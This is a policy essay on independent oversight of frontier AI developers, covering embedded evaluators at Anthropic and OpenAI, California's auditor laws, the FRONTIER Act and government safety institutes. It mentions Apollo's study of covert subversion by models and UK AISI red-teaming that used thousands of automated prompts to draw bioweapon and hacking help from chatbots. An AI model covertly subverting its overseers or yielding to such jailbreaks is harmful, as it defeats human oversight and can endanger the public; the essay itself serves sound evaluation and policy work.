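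Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the description fits because Goodfire is helping improve the product as well as assessing it.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Announced size or length | Limits on publication |
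|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert subversion by models, and whether OpenAI would notice it | Six people for four months | Redactions; extra conditions for what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | — | Redactions |
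| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | — | Redactions; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's rules on talking to staff are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee not on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

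Apollo also needs an attestation, a formal confirmation from OpenAI, before it can publish something it learned only from an employee. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if Apollo established it independently, perhaps from server logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the published report, but it works much less well when an employee has seen something that left no record.

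OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and can request delays to publication. It has agreed not to ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under a further restriction, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The risks of such models led METR to start assessing whole companies.

One safeguard partly makes up for this. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will read the full report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

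OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period generally restricts where people can work, or what they can work on, for some time after a sensitive assignment. It addresses both developers' fear that an evaluator will carry secrets to a rival, but it also noticeably limits the availability of evaluators in a field with a few hundred specialists. If Apollo's staff had to wait six months after a four-month assignment before working inside another developer, they could spend only four months in every ten on such work, unless they kept returning to OpenAI.

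### How far OpenAI's access falls short of the pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four bodies seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. Chiodo made the same argument for not relying on documents.

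The programme also lacks a general audit. As thezvi observes, none of the four bodies will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first task on Amodei's list. Apollo will compare claims with evidence, but only claims about how models behave. If OpenAI had promised to review every new model before staff could use it, no assessor would be responsible for checking whether it kept that promise.

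OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. thezvi, though critical, welcomes the choice of partners and thinks the agreements are worthwhile if they are a first step.

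Both descriptions can be accurate. A researcher with the checkpoints and records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run has deep access to that run but, unlike an employee, cannot follow a lead beyond it.

The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that auditors were haggling over small improvements in access during his last week, and that none of his colleagues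 could explain why, given Altman's promise.

These accounts come from people OpenAI had just dismissed, and they do not settle whether it had good grounds. But the terms OpenAI and Transluce have published support what the researchers say about access. The dismissals may also affect the assessments directly, because any OpenAI employee deciding how frank to be with Apollo will know that the company dismissed three colleagues who worked with outsiders.

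### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own assessors. Members of Transluce's team also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns, but the company under assessment therefore decides what counts as a conflict.

Gyges made the harshest case against this approach in September, before Anthropic and METR had announced their terms. He argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be a conflict of interest. David Sacks, a former White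 House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR refuses money from AI companies and Anthropic has no veto, which answers part of the criticism but not the complaint that METR lacks authority. Anthropic invited METR in, and METR has no legal power to stay if Anthropic withdraws the invitation.

METR funds its own work at Anthropic. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

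Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It said it was doing so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

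Accenture is also Anthropic's business partner. In 2025 the two companies agreed to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude, Anthropic's model, to help clients adopt it. In March 2026 Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture has projected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI will more than double in a year. A damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend.

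On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. METR meets all three, but they don't address the friendships and shared offices that worry Gyges.

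Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, and its contract with Accenture is not exclusive. Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but would also give it commercial ties to more of the companies it assesses. In September Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. A month later METR was the only body with that access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage.

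### What METR has published so far

By November 2026, METR had published no work that it attributed to the six-person team. Transluce's assessment at OpenAI was due to begin in December. The best available evidence about high-access work comes from a separate METR project at Anthropic, which began before Amodei's pledge and ended on 29 October.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks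 about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed the uncertainty and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders could hardly have produced this estimate and can hardly check it. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

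Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. His argument is serious, because much of the information that would demonstrate the danger would also help other developers create it. This overlap also means that the public has to rely most heavily on METR's word when the question is important.

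METR used its independence to disagree with Anthropic in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made outside disagreement inconvenient.

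For that project, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November report, whereas the six-person embedded team's agreement lets it redact only narrow categories of information. The team's first report will show how much of the evidence about training and computing power Anthropic redacts under those categories.

Even then, better access may not produce firm conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned in September that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Apollo's four claims are meant to be checkable,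 but "training did not reward subversion" is much harder to verify than a list of employees who can copy a model's weights.

### Six people in each of ten companies

When Anthropic announced the METR team, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him alongside more favourable comments. Krell would still rather have the arrangement than not, but he argues that six people with employee-level access will spend most of their time keeping up with an employee-level volume of documents. In his experience of large security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach and never get to the rest. He wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

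METR's November report took about 28 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. Six people working 46 weeks a year supply 276 person-weeks, so as a rough estimate they could do about ten studies of that size. That would cover many of the largest risks each year, but they could not continuously check every safety commitment, incident and training run, which is closer to what Amodei described. Krell is right about a full audit, but six people could still do a useful partial one if they chose their questions well and said clearly what they had left out.

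Extending the arrangement to other companies would be harder. If ten developers each took six embedded evaluators, for example, they would need to fill 60 posts. That is more than twice the number of technical staff at METR, and between a fifth and three-fifths of the 100 to 300 people who worked at specialist assessment bodies in 2025. If each evaluator stayed for two years and then spent six months away from sensitive work, every post would need 1.25 people, and the total would rise to 75. The arrangement would also need lawyers, security staff and managers.

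Salaries would not be the main obstacle. Sixty people on the highest salary METR has advertised would cost about $30 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year on average in the capacity it is building with Accenture.

The square-root staffing rule gives an estimate of how many more people are needed when teams are kept separate. Under the rule, a team of six can handle an average load of four specialists, because 4 + √4 = 6, so ten such teams, 60 people in all, can handle a load of 40. A single pool could handle the same load with 40 + √40 ≈ 46 people, 14 fewer, and would need fewer people unless relearning took up about 24% or more of their time. But a pool requires specialists to move freely between developers, which Anthropic's separation of the METR team and OpenAI's cooling-off periods both restrict.

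Sharing only part of the work saves few staff. Suppose half of it needed no company secrets, such as building tests or studying released models, and went to a common pool. The pool would need 20 + √20 ≈ 24.5 people. Each developer's own team would have a load of two and need 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4 people, or 34.1 across all ten. The total is 58.6, barely less than the original 60, because the smaller teams need proportionally more slack, which offsets most of the pool's savings.

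## Licensed private assessors in California and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own assessors, and either company can end the arrangement. California and the sponsors of a federal bill want a government agency to approve several private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and let developers hire from the approved list. An IVO would normally be a regional body, although developers would choose which one to hire and location would hardly matter. Companies already hire financial auditors in much this way, and European manufacturers hire notified bodies to check their products.

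The policy nonprofit Fathom sponsored the California bill on IVOs, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom argues that detailed rules would keep assessors using the same methods as the science advances. It prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who can improve their methods and who lose their licences if their work fails in practice.

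### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up the IVO scheme, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors in general. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. In writing the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether a body can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The law sets no minimum number of staff and no required specialisms, so the number of IVOs could vary widely depending on how strictly the agency defines "sufficient" expertise.

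SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A developer might still want an audit because, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. BSA, a trade association for software companies, warned in August that state designation could create an expectation that developers need an IVO even where other forms of accountability would work better. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also expects the scheme to grow but welcomes this, and told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

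Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding. The report does not have to include any findings about developers, so legislators may not learn what the IVO found.

AB 1405 imposes a requirement on auditors rather than AI developers. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR would probably not have to register to test a model's abilities at a developer's invitation if no state law were involved.

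To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws under which it audits, any certifications and a description of its procedures. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Applicants do not take an exam, so registration is not evidence of competence. An auditor must assemble a team with the right skills, but the agency may only discover that a team lacks them when someone reports misconduct through the register. It can then investigate and remove the auditor.

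AB 1405 has more specific independence rules than SB 813. An auditor must refuse the work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit anything it designed or ran for the client. It may not assign people who worked for the client on the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. This last rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic if the assessment had been a covered audit.

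Licensed accountants count as meeting these independence rules if they follow the rules of their own profession, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) already have departments that deal with such rules, while a nonprofit with 15 researchers would have to set one up.

Developers pay for the audits under both laws. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company "reasonable market rates" but forbids payment that depends on the result, though the IVO still has a financial interest in being hired again. Auditors fund the register through annual fees, which are capped at the reasonable cost of running it.

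Those fees could be high. The agency expected to need $5 million to $10 million a year to administer an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If the enacted version cost the same and fees covered all of it, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if there were 50 auditors, or $10,000 to $20,000 if there were 500. A flat fee at the upper end would keep out the small specialist bodies that the market needs, so the agency would do better to scale the fee to each auditor's revenue.

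### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

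| Tier | Threshold | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Annual compliance audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

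The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and spares start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that AVERI, Brundage's institute, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. That would extend audits to companies in the lowest tier.

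Every large developer would have to publish a framework, a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor would check each year whether the developer followed its framework, while an IVO would judge whether the framework, and the way the developer carries it out, is good enough. For example, a developer that promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons, and did so, would pass that part of the audit, but an IVO could still conclude that the tests were too easy.

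The auditor must have demonstrated competence but does not need a licence. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment terms may not depend on the findings, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other.

IVOs would need a licence from a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their methods and their staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, including rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding sources.

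A licensed IVO would have far more power than METR has at Anthropic. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in using models internally. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials had read it. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

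The bill would also address the shortage of assessors by having the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are from the industry. The first report would be due a year after enactment, when the licensing rules would be only about six months old. It could therefore describe the likely shortage but would contain little evidence of how the market was performing.

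### The bill in December 2026

House leaders referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, the bill's sponsors are now rewriting it.

The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office cites frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of the kind the bill is meant to displace. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline under which states could keep stronger protections. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's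 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They may face competition from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat joining the party's House leadership, who is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI supports compulsory third-party audits but has not endorsed the whole FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

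The outcome on state law affects staffing because, if several states each required an audit in their own format, the same few specialists would have to repeat work. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept reports from similar schemes where practicable, which would limit the repetition if other states did the same.

### If only a few bodies qualify

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an IVO from one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This sensibly avoids requiring companies to hire an IVO before any exist. But the first such licence would start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if that IVO could take on only one of them.

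METR spent 28 person-weeks on its November report on Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. If each six-monthly IVO report required four studies of that size, and five developers were in the top tier, the ten reports a year would take 1,120 person-weeks, or about 24 specialists working 46 weeks each.

Under the square-root staffing rule, *n* equally large IVOs sharing a load of 24 need 24 + √(24*n*) people between them:

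| Number of IVOs | Specialists needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 35.0 |

Five IVOs need about a fifth more people in total than one would. That seems manageable even for such a small field, though most of its specialists already have other work and some have industry ties that would disqualify them.

Capacity is the harder problem, because developers can only switch IVOs if another one has room for them. With five IVOs and five developers, each IVO would have one client and about seven specialists, of whom roughly five would be busy on average. A developer unhappy with its IVO could not move, because no other IVO would have five people free. If one IVO kept enough spare staff to take a second client, the total number of specialists would rise to about 40, and somebody would have to pay five of them to wait. Without that spare capacity, the licensed market would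 turn into five local bodies, each with a client that could not leave.

A shortage would hurt newcomers most. A developer that crossed a threshold after the scheme started would have 90 days to hire an assessor, while established companies would already have long-running contracts. A company that had just become a "large" developer would be especially vulnerable. It might have spent $1 billion and earned only $60 million in three years, so 60 days of the maximum penalty for failing to hire an auditor would equal everything it had earned. A court might well be lenient if no auditor was available, but few investors would want to rely on that.

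New assessors would have trouble too. They would need to show working methods and experienced staff before they had a client, and an established IVO could offer those staff a safer job. The bill does give small bodies another way in, because an IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, provided it remains responsible for the whole. SecureBio, for example, could test biological risks for all the competing IVOs without hiring lawyers or network security experts. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest and confidentiality rules as the IVO.

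### If many bodies qualify

A developer with many IVOs to choose from could look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act's standard makes this tempting because it requires an IVO to judge whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No accepted method exists for that calculation. Two competent IVOs could study the same evidence and disagree, and nobody could show that the more lenient one was wrong until a serious failure occurred.

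The bill would discourage generous verdicts mainly by threatening the IVO's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model that the IVO had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

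Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing proof of willful misconduct. This limit is reasonable because a nonprofit with 50 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But IVOs would have less to fear from lawsuits than accounting firms do, so the Under Secretary would have to do more to discipline them.

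The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would be an effective check on lenient IVOs, which would not know when a second team might repeat their work, but it would require more specialists.

The bill sets no minimum term for hiring an IVO, so unless the regulations added one, a developer could replace its IVO after a harsh report. American listed companies that change their auditor must announce it promptly and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. A similar rule for IVOs would cost almost nothing and would alert both the new IVO and the public to recent disputes.

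### Four accounting firms and their overseer

Financial auditing has had both problems at once. The GAO, which would study the IVO market, found in *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) that the Big Four audited 98% of American public companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the large companies it surveyed, 82% thought they had three or fewer firms to choose from. The Big Four still audit nearly every company in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, while smaller firms have a much bigger share of small clients.

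Large clients need auditors with offices in many countries, experts in their industry and enough revenue to survive a lawsuit. A firm cannot easily build all this without already having large clients. An AI assessor needs specialists in several fields and security that a developer will trust with its model weights, though not a worldwide network. Those fixed costs could also concentrate the IVO market in a few firms.

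Concentration also makes firms harder to punish. There were five big accounting firms until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after its role in the Enron fraud led to criminal charges. Three years later, American prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, but they agreed to defer prosecution as part of a $456 million settlement. A conviction might have left only three big firms. An Under Secretary with three IVOs would face the same difficulty, because revoking one licence could leave two developers without an assessor, and the other IVOs might not have the staff to take them on.

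Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It registers these firms, sets standards for their audits, re-examines samples of their work and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects.

In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits reviewed, compared with 20% for the American Big Four. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so neither figure applies to audits in general. Even so, the gap suggests that a more open market does not automatically produce better work, and that an overseer has to watch small firms closely.

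Registration with the PCAOB did not ensure that BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with hundreds of clients, carried out sound audits. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, banned the firm for failing to follow auditing standards in work that fed into more than 1,500 company filings. The case is a warning for California, which will require less proof of quality for its register than the PCAOB does in its inspections.

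The overseer can be captured as well. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, then improved its files before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The AI licensing office and the IVOs would recruit from the same small pool, so staff movement between them would be hard to avoid, and surprise inspections would not be useful if the inspectors' former colleagues knew about them in advance.

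### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues borrow from this system in their January 2026 paper. They want an "auditor of auditors" to check the quality of private audits. Their four AI Assurance Levels are meant to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, an auditor spends a limited time on particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

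Explicit levels make shopping for an easy auditor less useful. A developer could still choose a quick, shallow audit, but could not present it as a deep one. Two auditors could still apply the same level with different rigour, so the auditor of auditors has to look at the work itself.

The level also determines how many assessors the market needs. Suppose ten developers each need a yearly audit by a team of six. If a first-level audit takes four weeks, the ten audits require 240 person-weeks of work, or about five full-time specialists. If a second-level audit takes four months, they require about 22. A third-level audit lasts years, so each developer needs a full-time team and the total is 60. These figures include no slack, and deeper audits would probably need larger teams too, so the real difference is likely to be greater.

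A team doing first-level audits could visit 11 companies a year, so several bodies could easily compete. At the third level, each team would have only one client. A regulator that demanded third-level audits immediately would therefore create a shortage of audit teams and remove most of the competition that justifies a private market.

The FRONTIER Act instructs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments but does not mention these levels. A sensible rule would initially require the second level for very large developers, and a higher level only when the GAO's yearly study found enough capacity. The bill already requires more than a brief first-level visit, because it calls for "ongoing assessment" with reports every six months.

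### The case for government review

A government could also review the models itself. Developers could not choose a lenient reviewer, and officials can stop a release and use classified information about weapons and foreign attacks that a private IVO may never see. In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes, Amodei compared frontier models with aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. He would still let a qualified third party do the testing.

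The FRONTIER Act would give the government a narrower role. Private IVOs would investigate, and the Commerce Department would license them and intervene in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order on a new finding. Obernolte argues that this approach protects the public while giving developers clear rules and keeping the United States ahead in AI.

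This leaves a gap for risks that are serious but not imminent. If an IVO found a developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then give an opinion on that response, and the government would receive it. But the bill itself does not require the developer to follow the recommendations. The Under Secretary could require some corrective action by regulation, but without such a rule a developer could answer every report on time and change very little.

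The government would still need to hire experts if it licensed private assessors. The Commerce Department would have to judge whether an IVO's tests are sound, settle disputes over redactions and decide when to revoke a licence. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences, but many of the best candidates would work for IVOs or developers. The PCAOB had around 900 staff in 2025, several times the combined staff of all the specialist AI assessment bodies. An office for a handful of AI developers could be much smaller, but even 30 technical staff would be as many as METR had when it assessed four companies.

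## Government institutes, alone and in joint tests

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would need specialists to supervise private assessors. Britain went further in 2023 and set up the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose own staff test the models. It is the closest to a central body among today's AI assessors, but most of the developers it tests are American, which limits what British law could require of them.

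### What British taxpayers fund

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced UK AISI at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had roughly 100 staff in May 2026. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff as well as policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is probably higher. By either count, it is more than twice the size of METR.

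By May the government had committed £360 million to the institute. Its annual budget was about £66 million in September, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The government added £120 million in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over three years, this would raise the annual budget to a little over £100 million.

The institute works mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Its red team attacks a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. When one chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it did. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. According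 to The New York Times, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

Nonprofits around the world use the institute's evaluation software, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But the institute shares much of its taxpayer-funded research only with certain companies and government agencies.

Once leading models can solve a test, the institute also has to build a harder one to tell how much further they have advanced. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a fictional company's computer network. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, which it had never used before. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity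 test* (2026). The simulated network had no human defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack. The institute still considers the result a minimum estimate, because the models carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

UK AISI gets access to many models before release, but only because developers agree to it. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public, and the institute published findings six days after the announcement. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers get no information about how developers train their leading models.

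In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. The same problem had led METR to assess whole companies. The institute plans to publish draft standards on monitoring models and on transparency about automated research, but these will be voluntary too. Many of the letter's statistics come from the developers' internal estimates.

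### What a state can offer, and where it is weak

A public institute can use classified information, including facts about weapons that no nonprofit could lawfully hold. An assessor may need those facts to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon. UK AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

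Because the institute is publicly funded, its salaries also don't depend on pleasing a developer or a donor. The wider government is less independent of developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new state laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but ministers who want the credits have a reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies that the institute tests.

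The institute has so far survived changes of government, working under three prime ministers from two parties while its funding has grown. A nonprofit that depends on grants can rarely plan as far ahead.

Pay is the obvious weakness. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), less than two-fifths of the highest salary METR has advertised. Many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". Short stints appeal to people who want to serve for a while, but they make it harder to keep a lasting team. A specialist who stays two years, for example, might spend the first six months, a quarter of that time, learning the work.

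Strict conflict-of-interest rules add to the cost of joining. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early investment in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few experts would give up a gain that large, though most have far less to lose.

### The smaller American centre

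CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Nearly all of these companies are American, so the US government could regulate them far more easily than the UK government could.

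Yet the centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the amount has not changed for three years. The 2025 list of AI safety organisations estimated its technical staff at 10, and some people have left since. That estimate is consistent with the budget, since UK AISI spends about £660,000 a year for each of its roughly 100 employees, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would support about 11 people.

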